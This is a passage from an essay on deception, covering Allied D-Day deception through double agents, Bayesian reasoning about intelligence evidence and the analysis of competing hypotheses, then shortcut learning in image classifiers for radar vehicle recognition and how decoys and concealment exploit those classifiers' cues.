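- **Dummies.** The plan called for dummy landing craft in the estuaries of south-east England, with lights at night, and for dummy radio antennae near Dover.

The agents' reports seemed to confirm one another. In late April, Garbo reported that two American divisions had moved to the Dover area, when they were in Wales and Wiltshire. Brutus reported the same move a few days later. A German analyst might have thought each report ten times more likely if the divisions had moved than if they had not. Two such reports, if independent, would multiply the odds of a move by 100. But the same people controlled both agents and would have sent both reports wherever the divisions were, so the correct likelihood ratio for the two reports together was about 1.

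Most of these early signals were small facts, such as the badge of a unit or the town where it had its headquarters. The Germans themselves put them together into a picture of the Allied forces. In May they counted 79 divisions in Britain, but there were actually 52. (Tavares elsewhere gives the figures as 90 and 44.) The imaginary divisions mattered because a second landing would need troops.

The planners could also find out whether the Germans believed them. Garbo radioed a report to his German controllers in Madrid, who encrypted their assessment on an Enigma machine and sent it to Berlin. British codebreakers read these messages, often as fast as the Germans did. The committee built on the reports Berlin believed, and when Berlin doubted one, Garbo could blame a fictional sub-agent and the committee could invent a terminal illness for that sub-agent. Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross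 System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, adds that the committee learned about German plans from the questions Berlin sent its agents.

Current doctrine follows much the same principles. As Ryan and Singer describe it, American planners control a deception centrally so that every unit presents the same story. NATO doctrine also requires that the enemy be able to verify the story with its own sensors and sources in the time available, and that the deceiver have a way to check whether the enemy has accepted it.

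### After the landings

A real attack would expose most cover stories, but this one already included a landing in Normandy. The Germans should expect a landing there if Normandy was the main assault, but they should also expect a diversion elsewhere first if the main assault was still to come at Calais. The landing was about equally probable on either hypothesis, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1, and the most important true evidence of the campaign could leave the false belief intact. The size of the force might have counted against the story, but the Germans thought the Allies had far more divisions in reserve than they actually had.

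The committee also used a true warning to protect Garbo's reputation. With the Supreme Commander's permission, Garbo told Madrid during the night before the landing to stand by for an urgent message. The planners timed the message so that the Germans would receive it too late to move troops. Madrid did not forward it until 6.08 a.m., after the bombardment of the coast had begun. The warning did the Allies no harm, and Garbo could still say he had given it.

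Brutus then reported his surprise that Patton's army group had not moved. During the night of 8 June, Garbo reported that, after consulting his sub-agents, he believed Normandy was a diversion to draw off German reserves before an attack elsewhere, probably at the Pas de Calais. The planners had put the small facts first and the dramatic message last, the order Heuer advises against when a deceiver has to change the enemy's mind. It worked well enough here, presumably because the Germans already expected an attack at Calais and could fit the small facts into that expectation.

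Hitler had Garbo's report by ten in the evening on 9 June. By 7.30 the next morning he had cancelled an order to move reinforcements to Normandy, which stopped the 1st SS Panzer Division. A month later, German commanders in northern France still feared a second landing further up the coast.

### How much each channel contributed

Tavares thinks Garbo's message undeniably affected operations. English Heritage also considers his reports crucial, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South* notes that Field Marshal von Rundstedt cited them in his accounts of meetings with the high command. However, Berlin received other warnings too. A German agent in Stockholm, whom Britain did not control, came to the same conclusion at about the same time. Another agent there predicted attacks on Norway and Denmark.

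The historian Mary Kathryn Barbier doubts that Garbo, or even Fortitude as a whole, deserves so much credit. According to HistoryNet's summary of her book, Allied bombing had damaged the French transport network so badly that the German 15th Army at Calais probably could not have reached Normandy in time, whatever its orders. The Germans had also expected an invasion at Calais from the start, so Garbo at best reinforced a belief they already held.

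The bombing is the more serious objection. Four armoured and mechanised divisions did reach Normandy, so movement was possible, but nobody can say how many more would have arrived in time to matter. The objection about existing beliefs is weaker, because the planners had set out to reinforce what the Germans believed. But given those beliefs, the Germans might have kept many of the same troops at Calais without any deception.

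British intelligence concluded after the war that the German picture of the invasion forces came almost entirely from Garbo, Brutus and their associates. British intelligence had run those agents, so it was partly judging its own work. It is harder to argue that the dummies mattered, since few German aircraft got through to photograph them.

Fortitude North, the companion plan that threatened an invasion of Norway, shows how easily a planner could credit a deception's success to the wrong channel. The Allies broadcast radio traffic for a largely imaginary army in Scotland, but the German listening units in Norway had moved to Finland to intercept the Russians. Germany still kept about 250,000 troops in Norway. After the war, General Alfred Jodl, the German chief of operations, said that some 150,000 of them were there in case of an Allied landing, which Hitler had always feared. A planner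 who counted only the troops that stayed would have judged the radio deception a success, even though some of the units meant to hear it never did.

### Looking for what does not fit

Every detail added to a story gives the observer something else to check. An analyst can ask why a unit is in a particular place, what else should be visible if it is there, and who would benefit if the analyst believed the story. In June 1944, for instance, a German analyst might have asked why the Allies were leaving their most feared general idle in England while their troops fought for a foothold in France.

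The physicist R. V. Jones worked in British scientific intelligence during the war and developed his ideas about deception partly from practical jokes, especially telephone hoaxes. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, he describes a contest in which the observer opens as many channels as possible, while the deceiver blocks some and sends false signals, preferably consistent ones, through others. Jones advises the observer to add channels and make them more sophisticated, so that a false signal fails to match a genuine one. The analyst finds the deception through an incongruity, a detail that does not fit the rest, such as the wooden missiles or the calm tow-truck driver at the dummy Patriot site.

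Extra channels help a great deal if they are independent. A decoy that has a 60 per cent chance of fooling any one sensor has only a 13 per cent chance of fooling four independent ones (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). But Garbo and Brutus only seemed independent. The same committee had approved the story for both, so comparing their reports could not expose it.

Someone also has to follow up the incongruity. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes historians on two oddities in Garbo's case. He said he had a radio operator with a powerful transmitter and sent his messages at 100 watts, while other German agents in Britain had low-power sets that were harder to detect. His message of 8 June took just over two hours to send, dangerously long for a spy in hiding. The Germans might have wondered why the British had not caught him, but they kept trusting him.

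Michael Howard, the official historian of British deception, gives one possible reason in a passage that Coldspur also quotes. German intelligence officers in neutral cities such as Lisbon and Madrid were living well and cheating on their expenses, and they felt they were earning their keep as long as they provided some information. An officer who exposed his best agent would have had less information to send.

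Asking who benefits can also mislead. In December 1943, the British asked the American chiefs of staff for help defending against the V-1, a German flying bomb whose performance they had worked out. The chiefs suspected that Germany had planted the information to divert effort from the Normandy landings. Germany would have gained from the diversion, but the weapon was real. The chiefs sent a Princeton mathematician, H. P. Robertson, to examine the evidence, and it convinced him within an hour. In war, an enemy nearly always has a motive to deceive, so a motive alone is weak evidence of deception.

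### The paradox of alertness

It seems obvious that an analyst who is alert to deception should be harder to deceive. Heuer doubts it, and Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose that an analyst puts the odds of an attack at 1 to 9, or 10 per cent. A report then arrives that has an 80 per cent chance of appearing if an attack is coming and a 4 per cent chance if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 20:

1/9 × 20 ≈ 2.2

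The probability of an attack rises to 69 per cent. Now suppose the analyst suspects that the enemy plants such reports, and so puts the chance of seeing one without an attack at 40 per cent. The likelihood ratio falls to 2:

1/9 × 2 ≈ 0.22

The probability is now only 18 per cent, not far above where it started. The less an analyst trusts the evidence, the more the conclusion depends on the analyst's preconceptions. Heuer points out that there is no reason to expect those preconceptions to be right, and a good deception is usually built on them.

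Suspicion is rational if the enemy really does plant such reports that often, because 18 per cent is then the correct answer. Suspecting only unwelcome evidence does more harm. If one report multiplies the odds of the expected plan by 20 and another divides them by 20, the two should cancel out. But if the analyst suspects only the contrary report and lets it divide the odds by just 2, the pair multiplies them by 10. When the deceiver has written the report that fits the analyst's belief, the analyst discounts the true one. Some of the army analysts in the Tolcott experiment showed this kind of selective suspicion when they dismissed contrary reports as enemy deception.

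Suspicion can also dominate an analysis. Deception is an attractive explanation because it is orderly and confirms that the enemy is devious. Almost any evidence can fit it, since an analyst can attribute each contradiction to a cleverer deceiver. Heuer thinks the CIA had this problem when deciding whether Yuri Nosenko, an apparent Soviet defector, was genuine.

However, analysts and their superiors may prefer not to consider deception, because doing so casts doubt on what little evidence the analysts have. Heuer saw no agreement on whether American analysts were too suspicious or not suspicious enough, and no objective way to tell.

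### Ten compromised war plans

In ten of Barton Whaley's historical cases, an army's detailed plans reached the enemy before an attack. The enemy accepted all five fake sets of plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones as fabrications.

If the victims had accepted six plans at random, all five fakes would have been among them only about 2 per cent of the time (5 of the 210 possible combinations). They more likely judged the plans by how well they matched their expectations. A deceiver writes a fake to match those expectations, but a genuine plan lost through carelessness may not match them. Its loss can also look too convenient, because people prefer to explain an enemy's actions as deliberate rather than accidental.

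However, Whaley collected cases of surprise and deception. An army that obtained genuine plans, believed them and prepared its defences might not have been surprised, and so might not appear among his cases. The four rejections in five are therefore probably a poor guide to how often armies reject genuine plans. The five accepted fakes probably overstate deceivers' success, as Whaley's other figures do.

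Heuer's later example is less open to this objection, because it led to no surprise attack. In November 1977, President Sadat of Egypt announced he intended to visit Jerusalem. Israeli military intelligence judged the offer was most likely a deception to cover preparations for an attack. Egypt's surprise attack on Israel four years earlier made the suspicion understandable, but Sadat's offer was genuine.

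### Competing hypotheses as a remedy

Collecting more intelligence does not necessarily help. Heuer cites research in which extra information generally made people more confident without making them more accurate. His Analysis of Competing Hypotheses should help mainly by exposing evidence that fits more than one explanation. For instance, the radio traffic of Patton's army group fitted both a real army group and an imaginary one.

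But the method depends on which hypotheses the analyst writes down. If a German analyst in June 1944 had listed only "the main assault is at Calais" and "the main assault is at Normandy", the many reports of troops waiting near Dover would have conflicted with Normandy, and the method would have favored Calais. If the analyst had added "the Allies have invented an army group", almost no evidence would have conflicted with it. But almost no evidence conflicts with a hypothesis like that even when there is no deception, so the table can't show whether there is one. The analyst would still need evidence from a channel the Allies did not control.

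The controlled trials are discouraging even on simpler problems. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which 50 analysts were asked which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. The Dengo were the largest tribe, but by Bayes' rule the man was most likely to be from the Conda, with a probability of 46 per cent. Nine of the 25 analysts trained in the method chose correctly, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts whose answer was clear. Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

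The training did change how the analysts worked, partly for the better. Twenty of the trained analysts considered how well each piece of evidence distinguished between the tribes, compared with eight of the untrained. But only three trained analysts used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 of the untrained. This is not very surprising, because the method has no step for prior odds. Ignoring an expectation might help an analyst when a deceiver exploits it, but here the population figures were accurate and relevant.

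The trained analysts did not follow the method closely. Only five relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, as instructed, and only one applied the scoring rule consistently. They had received half a day of training, so longer practice might produce better results. But *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found no sign of a benefit in the probabilities that analysts gave in the same experiment. The trained analysts' probabilities were less consistent with one another and marginally less accurate.

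Dhami and colleagues describe one of the earlier, smaller trials, in which nine groups of three students used the method and all nine showed confirmation bias. The bias was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. This somewhat supports Heuer's suggestion that agencies appoint a devil's advocate or a separate staff to argue that the enemy may be deceiving them, though the trial tested neither arrangement.

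These trials also leave out much of what makes deception difficult. In the tribe problem, the captive had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could assume that everything he told them was accurate. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* notes that earlier evaluations of the method also used numerical evidence that participants could treat as perfectly accurate. A German analyst with reports from Garbo and Brutus, by contrast, first had to decide whether to believe either of them.

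## How a classifier comes to rely on cues

A German officer in 1944 could have wondered whether Garbo was honest, but an image classifier has no step for evaluating a source. It applies weights set during training, so its mistakes depend largely on what training rewards.

### Training as the lowering of error

For each training image, the classifier computes a probability for every label, and a formula called the loss converts these into a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If an image shows a launcher and the classifier gives "launcher" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. The training procedure works out whether a small increase in each internal weight would raise or lower the average penalty, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many thousands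 of times.

Any feature that helps lower the penalty gains weight, even the gravel under a launcher's wheels or the brightness of the picture. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. A network can lower its error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then fails on a cow on a beach. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives a military example. After training on a hundred images of a tank on gravel and a hundred of a truck on a meadow, a network may well label any vehicle on gravel a tank.

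### Two cues of unequal reliability

Suppose a classifier has to label vehicles as launchers or trucks, which are equally common in its training images. Shape matches the label in 90 per cent of these images. Background matches it in 95 per cent, because most of the launchers stood on gravel and most of the trucks on grass. Given the label, the two cues are independent, so an image with a misleading shape is no more likely than any other to have a misleading background. The weights that minimise the loss are then the logarithms of the likelihood ratios in Bayes' rule:

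shape: ln(0.90/0.10) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20

background: ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

The classifier adds the weight of each cue that points to a launcher and subtracts the weight of each cue that points to a truck. For a launcher shape on gravel, the total is 5.14, which corresponds to a 99.4 per cent probability of a launcher. The background has a larger weight than the shape, so it decides the label whenever the two cues conflict. For a launcher shape on grass, the total is 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, so the classifier labels it a truck, with a probability of 68 per cent.

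This is the best policy for the training images. The cues conflict in 14 per cent of them, made up of 9.5 per cent where the background is right and 4.5 per cent where the shape is right. Overall accuracy is 95 per cent, the same as for a classifier that ignored shape.

Now suppose the army uses the classifier in a place where both kinds of vehicle are equally likely to stand on gravel or grass. The background now matches the label only half the time, but the classifier still follows it whenever background and shape conflict, so accuracy drops from 95 to 50 per cent. Shape still matches the label 90 per cent of the time. The reported probabilities give little warning of the drop. The cues agree in half of the new images, and for these the classifier still reports a probability of 99.4 per cent, although it is right only 90 per cent of the time. In the other half, where the cues conflict,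 it is right 10 per cent of the time.

Arjovsky and colleagues built a similar problem from handwritten digits. They put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in another, then switched a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape matched the label only 75 per cent of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green, and the colour matched the label in 80 per cent of one training set and 90 per cent of another, but in only 10 per cent of the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4 per cent in training and 17.1 per cent on the test. A network trained on grey versions of the same digits scored 73.0 per cent on the test.

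A real network has to learn to detect cues from pixels, and some cues are easier to learn than others. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a false correlation is often simpler to detect than the real phenomenon. For example, a large green area is simpler to detect than the shape of a cow. A network may therefore use the background even when shape is the more reliable cue.

### Shortcut learning

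In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a "shortcut" as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the objects by their location instead of their appearance, so it did well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than guessing when the objects moved to other corners.

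Developers normally test a classifier on images set aside at random from the collection used to train it. Those images contain the same shortcut, so the test can't expose it. One classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

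Animals and people take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours in a maze but were smelling the paint. People recognise an object faster in its usual setting, but removing the setting affects their answers much less than it affects a network's.

### Radar images with the vehicle removed

The best-studied military example comes from radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), carried by an aircraft or satellite, makes images of the ground in any weather, by day or night. An image of a vehicle contains the bright vehicle, a dark shadow where it blocks the beam, and the surrounding ground, which engineers call clutter. For more than 25 years the main test of SAR classifiers has been MSTAR, a public collection of images that American government laboratories made in the 1990s, showing ten types of military vehicle. In the standard test,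 networks train on images taken looking down at 17 degrees and then classify images taken at 15 degrees. They now get about 99 per cent right.

The background is a strong clue to the vehicle type because the collectors often imaged every example of a type on the same piece of ground. All the ground was flat grassland, but the radar return from grassland varies with the height, density and moisture of the vegetation (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*). Researchers described the problem in 2004 and 2005, and *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) still listed it first among the dataset's flaws.

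Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how accurately a modern network, ConvNeXt-Small, classifies images with the vehicles blanked out. The network had already been trained on everyday photographs. Shaya set a square covering each vehicle to zero in both the training and the test images, and trained the network three times from different random starts. On MSTAR, blanking the central 96 by 96 pixels left a frame of ground only 16 pixels wide, yet accuracy was still 73.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Blanking a smaller square, 64 pixels wide, gave almost the same result, so the information was not concentrated beside the vehicle.

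The experiment also covered *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a much larger collection of images of 40 civilian vehicle types, built to replace MSTAR. Its five kinds of scene should have made the background less informative, but accuracy without the vehicle was still 63.3 per cent, 25 times the chance rate, when the training and test images came from the same scenes.

| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
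|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Position of the square only | not tested | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Several controls make the result more credible. The blank square was the same size in every image of a set, so it could not reveal the size of the vehicle. Shaya adjusted contrast using only the visible pixels, so the adjustment did not carry traces of the hidden vehicle into the rest of the image. The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always centred, so another network was given only the position of the square. It scored 5.2 per cent, so the position revealed only a little about the vehicle.

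One weakness is that the standard ATRNet-STAR test divides the images into training and test sets at random. Images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so some of the 63.3 per cent may come from recognising a particular patch of ground. That would still be a shortcut, but a narrower one than recognising a type of terrain.

### What a network trained on whole images uses

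Even if a network can identify vehicles from the ground alone, a network trained on whole images might not use the ground. Li and colleagues estimated how much eight networks relied on each region of the images in MSTAR. They replaced the vehicle, shadow and ground with noise in every combination, and calculated how much each region added on average to the score for the correct label. The ground accounted for 27 to 50 per cent of the total contribution, depending on the network. In the network with the highest figure, the vehicle accounted for only 27 per cent. That network also had the best test accuracy, 98.2 per cent, so a developer who chose by test score would have picked the network most dependent on the ground.

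Peng and colleagues replaced the ground in the test images with real ground from elsewhere in the MSTAR collection. Six networks that had scored between 96 and 98 per cent lost 48 to 73 points. With a blank background, which contains no evidence for the wrong vehicle, every network lost even more, 56 to 86 points. Part of the loss must therefore come from the unnatural look of the edited images, so the first result does not by itself prove that the ground misled the networks.

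Testing in a new place avoids this problem because nobody has to edit the pictures. In the official scene-change test for ATRNet-STAR, networks train on images from sandstone and bare soil and are scored on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Shaya's network identified 96.8 per cent of held-out images from the training scenes but only 22.8 per cent from the new ones. A network that saw only the square around the vehicle reached 30.8 per cent on the new scenes and beat the first network in all three. The background outside that square was lowering accuracy in the new scenes, as in the two-cue example.

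It does not explain most of the failure, though, because the network given only the square still fell from 94.7 to 30.8 per cent. Some of that drop may also come from the ground, because a typical vehicle filled a box of about 45 by 45 pixels in a square 80 pixels wide, leaving more than two thirds of the square as ground. Walls and trees probably also change how the vehicles themselves look on radar. The test therefore shows that background can mislead a network, but gives only a rough idea of how much.

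The blanked images might also have contained some of the vehicles' shadows. At a viewing angle of 15 degrees, a shadow on flat ground is nearly four times as long as the vehicle is high, so it could stretch beyond the square. But shadows should still have helped in the new scenes, where background-only accuracy was 6.9 per cent, hardly better than the accuracy achieved from the square's position alone.

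In Shaya's tests, SARATR-X relied on the background more than ConvNeXt did, even though it had more experience of radar. SARATR-X is a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks) that had learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden parts of them. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2 per cent on MSTAR and 67.5 per cent on ATRNet-STAR, four to six points above ConvNeXt, while the two models scored about the same on whole images. Perhaps learning to fill in missing terrain makes a model good at telling one patch of ground from another, but nobody has tested this explanation. In the new scenes, SARATR-X reached only 16.8 per cent on whole images. The makers of ATRNet-STAR, however, found it slightly better there than a ConvNeXt, so which model does better depends on how they are trained.

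The study was also limited to one main network and one radar model, each with a single training recipe. To save computing, Shaya capped the number of training images per vehicle type in the same-scene ATRNet-STAR tests, which partly explains why ConvNeXt scored 90.8 per cent on whole images when the dataset's makers had reported 96.0. Both collections are research benchmarks, and a military classifier trained on many kinds of ground might rely on the background much less.

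### A forced choice among known labels

An analyst who doesn't recognise a vehicle can write "unidentified". A basic classifier has to choose from its list. It usually turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

probability of a label = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all labels

Suppose a classifier gives an ordinary launcher scores of 5 for "launcher", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "tank". Softmax converts these scores into a 94 per cent probability of "launcher". An unfamiliar machine that matches nothing well might get 1, −2 and −3. Softmax uses only the differences between the scores, which are the same in both cases, so "launcher" again gets 94 per cent and the information that no label fits is lost.

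Shaya found that when a network must choose from a list of vehicle types, adding training images of some types from a new angle can make it worse at identifying the others from that angle. A network trained on images of all 40 types taken at 15 degrees identified 22.4 per cent of images taken at 60 degrees. Shaya then replaced half of the training images for 30 of the types with images taken at 60 degrees. The other ten types kept as many 15-degree images as before, but the network's accuracy on them at 60 degrees fell to 9.0 per cent. It assigned 89.5 per cent of the images of these ten types to one of the other 30, compared with the 75 per cent expected from random guessing. Shaya ran the experiment four times, with a different ten types left out each time.

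This probably happened because the viewing angle had become a cue. Every training image taken at 60 degrees showed one of the 30 types, so the general look of a 60-degree image counted as evidence for them. The network identified those 30 types correctly 68.6 per cent of the time at 60 degrees, so a user could easily have concluded that it worked at that angle. The effect was smaller when the angles were closer. Accuracy on the missing types fell from 41.0 to 28.7 per cent when the network had to go from 15 to 45 degrees, but only from 71.0 to 68.6 per cent when it had to go from 30 to 45 degrees.

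Operators normally know the angle of their radar. Shaya suggests that a system compare it with the nearest training angle for each candidate type, and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. Developers can also train a network to reject unfamiliar objects by showing it examples that belong to none of its classes. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023) used radar images of ships and of vehicles from another sensor for this purpose in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*. How well such training works depends on how well the examples represent the unfamiliar objects that appear later.

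### Texture, shape and newer vision models

A shortcut can also be a feature of the object itself, such as its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed these pictures to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which analyse an image with many small filters. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When people chose one of the two objects, they chose the shape 96 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a common CNN, chose the texture 78 per cent of the time. After training on photographs repainted in the styles of random artworks, which made texture useless as a cue, the same type of network chose the shape 81 per cent of the time.

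Later work casts doubt on how much these pictures show. The elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, so the picture contained more texture than shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing only the background texture raised the networks' shape scores. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports a user study in which agreement about which texture the original pictures contained was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

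Tests that set cues against each other also don't measure how much a network needs each cue in ordinary pictures. To measure that, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy after they smoothed away texture, but only 28 per cent after they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the shapes of an object's parts. People kept 98 per cent after smoothing and 76 per cent after shuffling. After shuffling, a ResNet-50 trained with more modern methods kept 62 per cent, and a version of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, kept 76 per cent, the same as people.

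But shuffling may destroy more information than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, estimated how much each alteration reduced the differences between categories, and compared alterations that did similar damage. In this comparison, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending the shapes, which suggests that they relied more on texture. But blurring also weakens the edges that define a shape, so this result doesn't settle the dispute. Vision transformers, a newer design that relates distant parts of an image to one another, generally kept more of their accuracy than CNNs under both alterations.

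Training data also affect which cues a network relies on. Burgert and colleagues trained the same type of network on everyday photographs, medical images and overhead images, and those trained on overhead images depended most on texture. This may be sensible for the task, since many labels were types of land, such as fields and residential areas, which people also recognise largely by texture. A network trained to identify vehicles from above might depend on texture less.

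### Training against shortcuts

In the two-cue example, developers can reduce the classifier's reliance on background by taking some of the training images from a second place where the background is uninformative. If half the images come from there, background matches the label 72.5 per cent of the time overall, and its weight falls from 2.94 to ln(0.725/0.275) ≈ 0.97. The classifier then follows shape whenever the two cues conflict, and its accuracy is 90 per cent in both places. In this simple case, shape outweighs background once more than one image in nine comes from the second place. However, accuracy in the original place falls from 95 to 90 per cent, so a developer who tests only there will think the change has made the classifier worse.

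Collecting radar images in many places is expensive, so researchers often create variety artificially. Peng and colleagues replaced the ground in training images with random noise or removed it, and added a penalty when the network's internal features for the same vehicle changed with the ground. Swapping real ground into the test images then lowered the six networks' accuracy by at most 5 points, compared with 48 to 73 before. The new training reduced their accuracy on unedited test images by no more than 1.3 points. But brightening the ground relative to the vehicle still lowered the accuracy of three networks by 18 to 22 points. The real ground also came from the same radar as the vehicles, so that swap was an easier test than moving to a new place.

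Sometimes developers can remove the false cue directly. Geng and colleagues found that in some widely used MSTAR picture files, the ground around one vehicle type was much brighter than around another. A network trained on these files scored 97.2 per cent, but only 65.3 per cent on versions of the images with balanced contrast. A network trained on balanced images from the start scored 88.5 per cent, so about nine points of the original score probably came from the difference in brightness.

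Masking the background also helps, and produced the rise from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent in the ATRNet-STAR scene-change test. But the system must first locate the vehicle, and a close mask requires an accurate outline, which is hard to draw before anyone knows what the vehicle is. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) proposes a network that learns to separate vehicle from ground without hand-drawn masks.

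Causal training is meant to make a classifier rely only on features that would still predict the label if conditions changed. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) adds a second network that learns to strengthen features of the vehicle and weaken those of the ground. This raised the accuracy of four networks on the standard MSTAR test by 0.9 to 5.8 points. The ground helps classifiers on that test, so removing that cue alone would be unlikely to raise accuracy. The second network may have improved the classifiers in another way too, and the experiments did not include a change of scene.

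Arjovsky and colleagues did test their method, invariant risk minimisation, under changed conditions. It keeps training images from different places separate and looks for features that have the same relation to the label in all of them. With the coloured digits, it raised test accuracy from 17.1 to 66.9 per cent, compared with 73.0 per cent for a network given the digits without colour. But it needs training data in which the false cue is more reliable in some places than in others. If every launcher stands on gravel in every training set, the method cannot identify gravel as a false cue. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also gives a simple case in which the method selects a rule that does worse in new conditions.

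### When a cue outside the object is worth using

Removing everything outside the vehicle would also remove useful evidence. *Integrating Target and Shadow Features for SAR Target Recognition* explains that a radar shadow, though it lies on the ground, shows the vehicle's outline. Shaya cites a 2018 study in which 77.0 per cent of MSTAR vehicles were identified from their shadows alone, close to the 73.3 per cent that the newer network achieved from the ground alone. Unlike the surrounding ground, the shadow moves with the vehicle. Its shape changes with the viewing angle, however, so a classifier still needs training images from suitable angles.

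Even the background may deserve some weight, because air defence crews choose sites for practical reasons, such as a clear view and access to a road. Suppose that background in the new place still matches the label 70 per cent of the time. It is then still a useful cue, but its correct weight is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, enough to make the classifier more or less confident but too little to overrule shape. If the classifier keeps the old weight of 2.94, background overrules shape whenever the two disagree, and accuracy is 70 per cent, where shape alone would give 90.

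A classifier can also rely too heavily on a feature of the object itself. The shape of a launcher, for example, is not enough to identify a real one once wooden dummies appear. A network that relied on shape could pass every test that changed only the scene, and only a test that included dummies would reveal the problem.

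## How decoys and concealment exploit a classifier's cues

An army can deceive a classifier about a launcher by building a wooden copy, hiding the real launcher's shape under a net, or printing a pattern on its roof that lowers the classifier's score. The copy reproduces a signature that the sensor measures, so it may fool a person too. The net disrupts a cue that the classifier needs. The classifier uses the printed pattern as evidence, but the pattern means nothing to a person looking at the same picture.

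### Copying a signature

No observer can tell a dummy from a real launcher if both produce the same picture. If an army sets out 30 dummies alongside ten real launchers, each of the 40 objects has a 25 per cent chance of being real. The two-cue classifier would still assign a 99.4 per cent probability of "launcher" to each one on gravel, because its training images contained no dummies. An analyst who knows roughly how many dummies the enemy owns can start from an estimate near 25 per cent.

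A second image classifier helps little against a good copy, because both receive the same shape. A closer view or a lower angle helps more, since it may show joints, wood grain or a missing underside. A second type of sensor can help most, if the deceiver has not copied what that sensor measures.

Deceivers are trying to close that gap. Brüggmann (2026) reports in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* that Russia has imported inflatable aircraft, tanks, air defence systems and guns worth about 110 million euros, mostly from China. He writes that the newer ones imitate heat and radio emissions and can deceive radar. A decoy that copies several signatures could fool several sensors together, and their agreement would then be no better evidence than the agreement between Garbo and Brutus. The value of the imports shows that Russia wants such decoys, but it does not measure how often they work.

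### Kosovo as a human baseline

During NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, Yugoslav troops set out dummy tanks, guns made of logs and old truck wheels, and a false bridge of plastic sheeting to deceive the people choosing targets. NATO aircraft mostly stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences, so pilots had few cues for identifying targets.

Nobody knows how many bombs NATO dropped on decoys. In June 1999 the Pentagon put Yugoslav losses at about 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and up to 450 guns and mortars. A NATO review that September lowered the figures to 93, 153 and 389. In 2000, John Barry and Evan Thomas reported in Newsweek's *The Kosovo Cover-Up* that U.S. Air Force investigators on the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks, 18 carriers and 20 guns. NATO defended its higher figures, which also relied on pilots' reports and cockpit video. The Yugoslav army had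 also had time to remove wrecks.

Some of the gap between 93 tanks and 14 may come from missed shots, tanks that the Yugoslavs towed away, and vehicles that more than one pilot claimed, so the gap is not a count of decoys. NATO's own review listed some strikes on decoys, so pilots did bomb them, but the figures cannot show how often.

### Decoy drones with radar lenses

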